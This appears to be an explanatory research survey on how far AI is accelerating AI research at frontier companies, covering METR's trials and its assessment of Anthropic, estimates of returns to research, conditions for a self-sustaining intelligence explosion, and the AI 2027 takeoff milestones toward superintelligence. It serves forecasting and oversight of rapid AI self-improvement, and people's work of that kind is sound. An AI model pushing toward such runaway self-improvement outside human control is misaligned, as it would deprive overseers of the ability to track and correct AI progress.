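This steering may affect what kind of progress automated research produces more than whether it produces any. In the first section's example, AGI is 5.3 years away at the present pace. Suppose that a fifth of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from work that can be scored quickly and reliably, and that AI makes only this work ten times as fast. AGI would then be about three years away. If half the gain came from such work, AGI would be 1.8 years away. Both estimates hold only if quickly tested improvements don't run out and enough of them would eventually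 produce AGI without research that takes longer to test.

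## How much AI has sped up research inside AI companies so far

AI companies have now relied on AI for long enough to give some idea of how much scarce chips, weak judgement and slow feedback limit research in practice. But it is hard to measure how much AI has sped up their research, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them and the companies keep most of the relevant data secret.

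### Randomised trials and surveys

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

The tools in that trial are now out of date, and work on open-source software is not AI research. But the developers' beliefs about how much AI helped them were off by about 40 percentage points, which still matters because many company figures come from asking staff the same question.

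METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the new developers. Neither result was clearly different from zero, and METR (2026) considers both unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

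The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks it probably understated the speed-up. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful. METR has considered giving everyone fixed tasks, which would at least stop developers from choosing what to submit.

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might save days making an interactive chart that hardly matters to the project.

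Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

### What the companies report

As of November 2026, Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic also estimates that AI at least "collaborates" in more than 90% of its work. "Collaborates" is the fourth of six levels on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The estimate combines the top three levels, so it does not show how much of the work AI does under only high-level supervision.

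Anthropic's contributors have also each added more code per day than in 2021–2024: 2.5 times as much in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second.

OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much AI its researchers use. By November, its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each day of human work, up from 3.1 in mid-August. Use varies widely between researchers. According to dprkay's reading of a graph in OpenAI's September report on research acceleration (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), a researcher at the 90th percentile used about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August. That was twice as much as five weeks earlier and about 12 times the median.

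These figures don't show how much more research gets done. As noted earlier, OpenAI's use of AI has grown far faster than the number of experiments it runs. A company could also use a lot of AI simply because it is cheap compared with researchers' time.

Staff estimates are closer to what forecasters want to know, but less reliable. Anthropic's figure of a fourfold gain in March 2026 came from a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. Redwood Research wanted to know what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is probably too high. Shortly before Anthropic announced the model behind those gains, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic only about 1.6-fold, up from 1.4-fold at the start of the year.

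Surveys can overstate or understate how much AI speeds up research. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a survey as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### Inferring a speed-up from the amount of code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid opinions by starting from the eightfold rise in code. Suppose that a researcher spends a share β of the working day on coding before AI arrives, and that AI helps with nothing else. (This β is unrelated to the one in the equation for algorithmic progress.) In the simplest economic model,

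researcher speed-up = M^β

where M is the factor by which code output rises. If coding takes half the day, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This model assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between coding and other research work is 1. Kwa found that other values hardly change the answer:

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
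|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must code far more than eight times as fast. If code can easily replace other work, they code nearly all day, so a much smaller hourly speed-up is enough. The two effects happen to almost cancel out when code output rises about eightfold.

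The estimated speed-up depends much more on the share of time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose 50% because it was about the middle of what colleagues found reasonable. At 30% the formula gives a speed-up of 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3.

Each line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with code where mistakes are costly, and allowing for this reduces Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, output has risen only 4.4-fold and the researcher speed-up is about 2.

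Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and later models don't seem much wordier to Kwa. A harder problem is that people use AI to write code that nobody would have written by hand. Staff at METR have used it to build things such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, which is nice to have but adds little to the research. Some people may also write more code because writing it with AI is fun. A reader of Kwa's post reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

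The estimate could also be too low, since it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the speed-up would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. A figure between 2 and 3 seems reasonable for the spring of 2026, but it is weak evidence of the speed-up in the autumn, when Anthropic's staff had stronger models.

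### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better test of whether research has sped up is whether the models are improving faster. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied this at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

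Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work.

METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any confidential information. According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions mentioned in the first section because the information could help other companies go faster. Readers cannot see, for example, the estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of what might slow research down. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models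 more capable. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

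That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other reasonable methods, such as different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these methods fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone are not enough to tell whether the speed of progress has barely changed or nearly tripled.

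Adding models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4, and METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the estimate from its models alone would be more reliable.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement also rests on the redacted evidence, so it may be better supported than it appears from the public figures, but outsiders can't check.

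Even people who follow the subject closely had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR is much less inclined to credit AI with the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, when it thinks other factors played a large role.

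Anthropic's staff also disagree about how much of the speedup in research came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

METR confidently rules out the simplest alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But a single model could still have received an unusually large amount of compute. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models, and extra compute could be part of the reason. Such a jump would temporarily raise the average pace of progress even if research had not sped up.

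A single jump, if one occurred, would explain only part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone could fit a jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but the unreleased models' scores do not. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, progress after the jump was still 1.63 times as fast as before it.

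A change in training methods is harder to dismiss as an explanation for faster progress. In 2024 OpenAI began to release reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of these models. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration that year came from OpenAI's models and did not appear in Anthropic's. Anthropic had a similar acceleration, also about twofold, in late 2025, perhaps only because it adopted the same kind of training on a large scale about a year after OpenAI.

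On that view, coding agents have little to do with the faster pace. OpenAI's researchers also use them heavily, but nostalgebraist sees no second doubling, which would have put the leading models at four times their original pace. The timing also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered most at the start. METR's reasons for crediting AI with the pace in October 2026 are redacted, so the public evidence isn't enough to choose between the two explanations. Both could be right, since AI may help researchers get more out of the new methods.

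Tuning to benchmarks could also inflate the figure, but only if Anthropic had started doing more of it, because a constant amount would raise every score without changing how fast scores improve. METR also warns that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

AI's help probably explains a good part of the acceleration, but accepting the 80% figure means trusting METR's reading of evidence that few people have seen.

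### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace of research, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much it has sped them up. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation begins with chips. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so software has to supply all the extra progress. If *w* is the share of past progress that came from software, then

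pace of software research = 1 + (overall pace − 1) ÷ *w*

If the overall pace doubles and *w* is one half, software research must go three times as fast as before. With the hypothetical growth rates from the first section, *w* is 42% and software research must go 3.4 times as fast. Epoch AI's higher estimate of software progress would lower that to about 2.7. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

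Next, Cotra allows for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ between them is 1, a tripling of software research with no extra compute takes nine times the labour. That gives a range of 4 to 9. This step is the most fragile, because nobody knows σ:

| Assumption about labour and experiment compute | Labour needed for software research to go twice as fast | Labour needed for three times as fast |
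|---|---|---|
| σ = 2, equal weights | 3.3× | 6.1× |
| σ = 1, equal weights (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| σ = 0.83, equal weights | 4.5× | 12× |
| σ = 1, labour has one third of the weight | 8× | 27× |
| σ = 0.5, equal weights | unlimited | impossible |

The last row also implies that if AI has made software research much more than twice as fast by supplying labour, σ cannot be 0.5 with balanced inputs. Either labour can replace compute more easily than that, or researchers were already the scarcer input. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. If it grew faster, or if AI helped researchers waste less of it, they would need a smaller speed-up.

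Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. After several months at the higher pace, researchers have used up more of the easy improvements than they otherwise would have, so they need still more help to maintain that pace. Cotra guesses that this raises the required researcher speed-up to about 10.

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on timing. Suppose software research goes 2.5 times as fast, which at first takes 6.25 times the labour. If efficiency triples each year at the old pace, returns to research (r) are 1.4, and researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work, the multiple needed to sustain that speed would rise to about 11 after three months and about 20 after six. Cotra's 10 is therefore reasonable if AI's contribution became large only recently, but low if it became large early in 2026.

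The biggest uncertainty, however, is the doubling that Cotra starts from. The table applies the first two steps to other estimates of the overall speed-up, assuming half of past progress came from software. It leaves out the last step, which would raise every figure.

| Overall speed-up | Software research | Researchers, if AI caused all of it | Researchers, if AI caused 80% of the extra pace |
|---|---|---|---|
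| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternatives) | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.8× | 3.2× | 2.7× |
| 1.63 (dprkay, after a jump) | 2.3× | 5.1× | 4.0× |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 2.8× | 7.8× | 6.0× |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's alternatives) | 4.8× | 23× | 16× |

At 1.4, the result is close to Kwa's estimate from code, although that estimate covers an earlier period and only the gain from coding. At 1.9, researchers must be getting far more help than that. Estimates of how productive AI makes researchers therefore differ partly because people read the benchmark scores differently.

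Cotra notes that the figure of 10 "lines up surprisingly well" with reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That number came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. If the staff were thinking of speed rather than value, as METR suspects people often do, the true gain would be smaller.

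Cotra's estimate also lies between Redwood Research's earlier guess of a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's earlier estimate of about fortyfold. A tenfold speed-up, as Cotra defines it, means each researcher does ten days' work in one, as if they could think, read and type ten times as fast. This is more useful than having ten times as many staff, because they would have to divide up the work. Anthropic probably could not have achieved it by hiring.

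### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. To meet it under the version that took effect in July 2026, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

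In April, Anthropic said that AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

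In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic then said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

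The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling as much as an observed one. Cotra reads METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But METR measured the increase from Anthropic's rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's models had improved faster earlier, a doubling by METR's measure would be less than a doubling under the policy.

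## Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A company could double its pace of progress once without ever doubling it again. Suppose AI multiplied a company's research effort by ten and then stopped getting better at research. Progress would speed up, then slow as researchers used up the easier ideas, until it returned to the pace that hiring alone could support. The company would keep only a head start. In the standard equation, its algorithmic efficiency would eventually be 10^r times higher than it would otherwise have been. If r is 1, that is a tenfold gain, which would bring AGI at most 11 months closer in the first section's example.

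A gain compounds if the better AI it produces leads to further gains. Suppose a round of hiring produces one extra doubling of efficiency, and the resulting AI produces another *f* doublings. Those lead to *f* × *f* more, and so on, so that

total doublings = 1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 0.5, the hiring eventually produces two doublings, and if *f* is 0.9, it produces ten. If *f* is above 1, every round is larger than the last and the total has no limit. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no staff or chips.

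A loop below that threshold can still bring AGI much sooner. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation in which full automation produces 3.5 years of progress in its first year, with no new chips, even though r is only 0.7.

### Diminishing returns

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. AI companies can't repeat the gains they made by removing duplicated text from their training data, for example, or by correcting the balance between the size of their models and the amount of data.

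Chan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and others, which looked at computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. It found that keeping up the same rate of progress in each field took substantially more research over time.

For technology as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which makes r about 0.3. It estimates that research effort grew 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. That is a 36-fold increase, but with r at 0.3 it only triples the level of technology. If r were this low for AI research, the feedback loop would fade quickly.

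### Estimates of r

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, then

r = doublings of efficiency per year ÷ doublings of research effort per year

For example, if efficiency triples each year (1.6 doublings) while effort grows 2.3-fold (1.2 doublings), r is 1.3.

Ege Erdil and colleagues made an early estimate for software in 2024, using computer chess. Chess programs have ratings, so the researchers could follow their improvement over time instead of relying on a single average. They found an r of 0.83, which suggests that the speed-up would fade.

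In a 2025 analysis that Chan and colleagues rely on, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found higher values for AI. They measured effort by how much researchers published in each of three subfields.

| Field | Best estimate of r | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2–1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

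Publication counts are a poor measure of research effort because ideas cross between fields. Language models use "residual connections", a technique inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language research papers leaves that work out. Most leading companies' research also never appears in a journal.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power after ChatGPT's release. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency tripling each year, r comes to just under 1.

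That figure still assumes that compute grows along with labour. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so only labour grows. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labour is 1, r falls to a third of its value. The OpenAI estimate then falls to about 0.3 and the highest subfield estimate falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, so none of the loops would sustain itself on this measure.

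But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the estimated growth of total effort and so raise the estimate of r. Nobody has good enough data on academic computing to make the correction.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

Estimates of r also depend on how fast efficiency has grown, which is just as uncertain. Epoch AI has collected estimates for language model training that range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year. The 3-fold estimate, from 2024, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

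To estimate how fast training efficiency is growing, researchers need each model's release date, capability and training compute. Companies have published little about training compute since 2024, and models soon reach the top scores on most benchmarks, so few models can be compared over long periods. With so little data, a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise 244-million-fold in a year.

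More elaborate statistical methods also have weaknesses. One assumes that every company has equally good methods and data at any time, which is plainly untrue. Whitfill argues that correcting this could reduce the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Researchers can also overestimate efficiency gains when a small model learns from a larger one, as DistilBERT did. They usually count only the small model's compute, even though the larger model had to be trained first. These gains let a company run more AI workers, but don't by themselves improve its best model.

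A simpler comparison supports the lower estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did, yet it scores far better on a broad test of knowledge. That implies efficiency grew 2- to 5-fold a year. Epoch AI's higher guess includes improvements made after a model's initial training, which most of the other estimates largely miss.

The table shows what r would be at different rates of growth.

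| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort grows 2.3-fold a year | r if effort grows 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 20-fold | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The first row is roughly the gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified, minus those from improvements that help more in larger training runs. It applies if training compute stops growing and researchers can't find improvements that work without that growth.

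The estimates of r in the bottom rows may be too high for another reason. If progress sped up when companies began training models to reason, the highest growth rates of efficiency apply only to recent years. Research effort has also grown faster in those years, because companies now use so much AI in their research. Dividing a recent growth rate of efficiency by an older growth rate of effort therefore overstates r.

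### Cheaper AI workers and more capable ones

Any model with a single r assumes that enough mediocre researchers can match a genius. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI relaxes that assumption and sets two conditions for an explosion. The computing power needed to run each AI worker must fall fast enough for a fixed stock of chips to support a growing workforce, and AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks it could not do would slow research, and if it only learned new tasks, the same number of AI workers would have to cover more work.

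Each condition requires its own version of r to exceed 1. For the cost of running AI, Tadepalli estimates 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This estimate is based mainly on the fall in the compute models need to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. That measure bears more directly on the size of an AI workforce than training efficiency, which most estimates of r use.

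The estimate for the range of tasks AI can do is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. It comes from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the length AI can complete automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

When Tadepalli drew the uncertain values at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough but did not get cheaper quickly enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges for these values reflect a scattered set of published estimates.

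Efficiency growth mattered more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases where efficiency grew most slowly, but occurred in 85% of cases in the fifth where it grew fastest. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it probably overstates the chance of an explosion. It also leaves out AI with better research taste than any human, which could make an explosion more likely.

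### Cunningham and colleagues' test

All these estimates describe what would happen if research effort grew in step with efficiency, or as AI took over more tasks. Cunningham and colleagues test whether today's AI is raising research effort fast enough. Their condition is

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The left side, *f*, is the strength of the loop. The 6.5 reflects how much algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, judging by how scores have risen with training compute.

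Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, because both efficiency and research effort had roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. A doubling of efficiency would add 4.5 points, which would roughly double research effort and so produce the next doubling. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

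To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9% per point. The strength of the loop is therefore 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so progress would not keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

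The 9% is probably too high. It is based on the staff's own estimate, and it measures what researchers get done, while the condition concerns all research effort, including experiments. If labour has a third of the weight and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. That is 3% per point, which lowers the strength to about 0.2, the top of Naam's range. Also, the fourfold figure was for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

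The value of r could be too low, however. The table shows the strength of the loop for different values of both.

| Rise in research effort per ECI point | r = 0.83 (chess) | r = 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | r = 1.9 (language models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 9% | 0.49 | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.9 |

With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models, 1.9, the loop would already be just strong enough to sustain itself at 9%. But that estimate is the return to more published research, while Cunningham and colleagues count staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its cost. Multiplying one study's r by the other's gain per point therefore mixes two kinds of effort. Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI measure is closer to Cunningham and colleagues' definition, and it gives almost the same r as theirs.

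The conclusion that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration is more seriously in doubt because it depends on an estimate of how fast efficiency grows. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and effort grows threefold, then r is 2.1 and the strength of the loop is 1.2, which would reverse the conclusion. The estimate it rests on could easily be wrong by enough to do that.

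### What METR's finding changes

Cunningham and colleagues published their test in September 2026, seven weeks before METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold of 1. When the earlier calculation is applied to growth rates, a loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of software progress if the company keeps hiring at a steady rate. If software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, the required strength is about 0.67, which is still well below 1.

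Anthropic has also kept adding staff and chips, so nobody has seen whether its progress would keep accelerating without those additions. A single estimate of the pace is not enough to tell, because it could reflect a one-off jump.

METR's work suggests that the 9% is out of date. Anthropic's staff put their gain at fourfold in March and about 12-fold in October, a threefold rise. If the model behind the October figure scored seven ECI points higher than the one behind the March figure, the gain rose 17% per point, just above the threshold for the loop to sustain itself when r is 1. A larger difference in scores would put the rise per point below the threshold. If labour has only half the weight in research, the difference would have to be about three and a half points or less for the loop to sustain itself.

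This calculation is no more reliable than the two informal staff polls it uses, but it shows how a loop that was too weak on average over 16 points could be strong enough now. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are close to the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their view isn't a second measurement.

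### Whether the loop is getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per ECI point to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could do almost nothing useful in a laboratory. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. In another Anthropic comparison, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

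Companies' spending offers another way to estimate the gain:

rise in research effort per ECI point = (value of a point in extra AI workers) × (share of research spending that goes on running AI)

Cunningham and colleagues cite research implying that a model one point better does the same work as adding 15–30% more copies of the old one. If the figure is 30% and r is 1, a company would have to spend just over half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. If the figure is 15%, the whole budget would not be enough. No company has published the share it spends on running AI. OpenAI's share has probably risen fast, given that much more of its research compute now goes to coding agents.

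The formula assumes that companies divide their budgets sensibly and that a better model is worth some fixed number of extra copies of an older one. The formula understates the gain if better models can do work that no number of older ones could.

Other evidence, however, suggests that AI runs out of improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People working on the same problem had needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents' first gains cost less, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent per run.

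Cunningham and another METR researcher compare finding improvements to picking apples. An agent soon picks every apple within its reach, and a hundred more agents of the same height can't reach any higher, so spending more on the current model adds little. Taller agents could reach more apples, so the strength of the loop depends on how much further each new model can reach and how many improvements there are to find at that height. This would explain how AI could find many improvements at first without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

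Even a loop that passed the threshold would fall below it again as software neared its limits. The effect on the date of AGI depends on whether that happens before or after AI reaches human level.

### Figures that companies could publish

AI companies could reduce much of this uncertainty with data they already have or could collect. To estimate how fast efficiency is growing, researchers mainly need to know how much compute went into each model since 2024, including training after the initial stage. Results from training runs of several sizes would also show how much of that growth depends on using more compute. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else would remove only 24%.

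To measure research effort, outsiders need to know how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI, and how quickly each part is growing. Headcounts alone are misleading because they include people who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for total annual research spending and a price index, because chip prices fall while salaries don't.

The gain per ECI point is the hardest to measure. The best evidence would be a randomised trial in which researchers worked with models of different ability. Companies could also report what share of their technical advances came from AI. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. The full list would let researchers check Tadepalli's assumption about how quickly AI takes over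 the remaining work.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures. Current rules either don't cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to report. Companies have a reason to object, since the figures could help their competitors, but companies could share the figures with a government or an auditor in confidence.

*An apple picking model for AI R and D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that experiments are unlikely to settle the question in the next year or two. Today's models can't carry out the whole research process, so experiments with them would find diminishing returns even if a later model could avoid such returns. That is a good reason not to treat one measurement as final. If companies repeated the measurements with every new model, outsiders could see whether the strength of the loop was rising towards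 1 and how quickly.

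## How the assumption moves the dates in scenario forecasts

Nobody knows how strong the feedback loop is, but anyone who forecasts a date for AGI has to assume something about it. A few forecasters have published enough of their reasoning for a reader to change that assumption and see how far the date moves.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the assumptions behind the scenario's last and fastest stage in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 such coders for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer.

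Three further milestones follow. A superhuman AI researcher does everything the best human AI researcher does, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than that. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. A superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research, so AGI would arrive somewhere between that milestone and ASI.

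Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to cross each gap without AI's help, and how much AI speeds up software research at each milestone. They assume the stock of chips stays fixed throughout.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) |
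| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000× | – | April 2028 |

The speed-up therefore turns about 118 years of human work into 13 months. To see roughly how, suppose that the speed-up rises smoothly from *a* at one milestone to *b* at the next, by the same percentage for each human-year's worth of progress. If people alone would need H years, then

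years taken = H × (1 − *a* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*a* × ln(*b* ÷ *a*))

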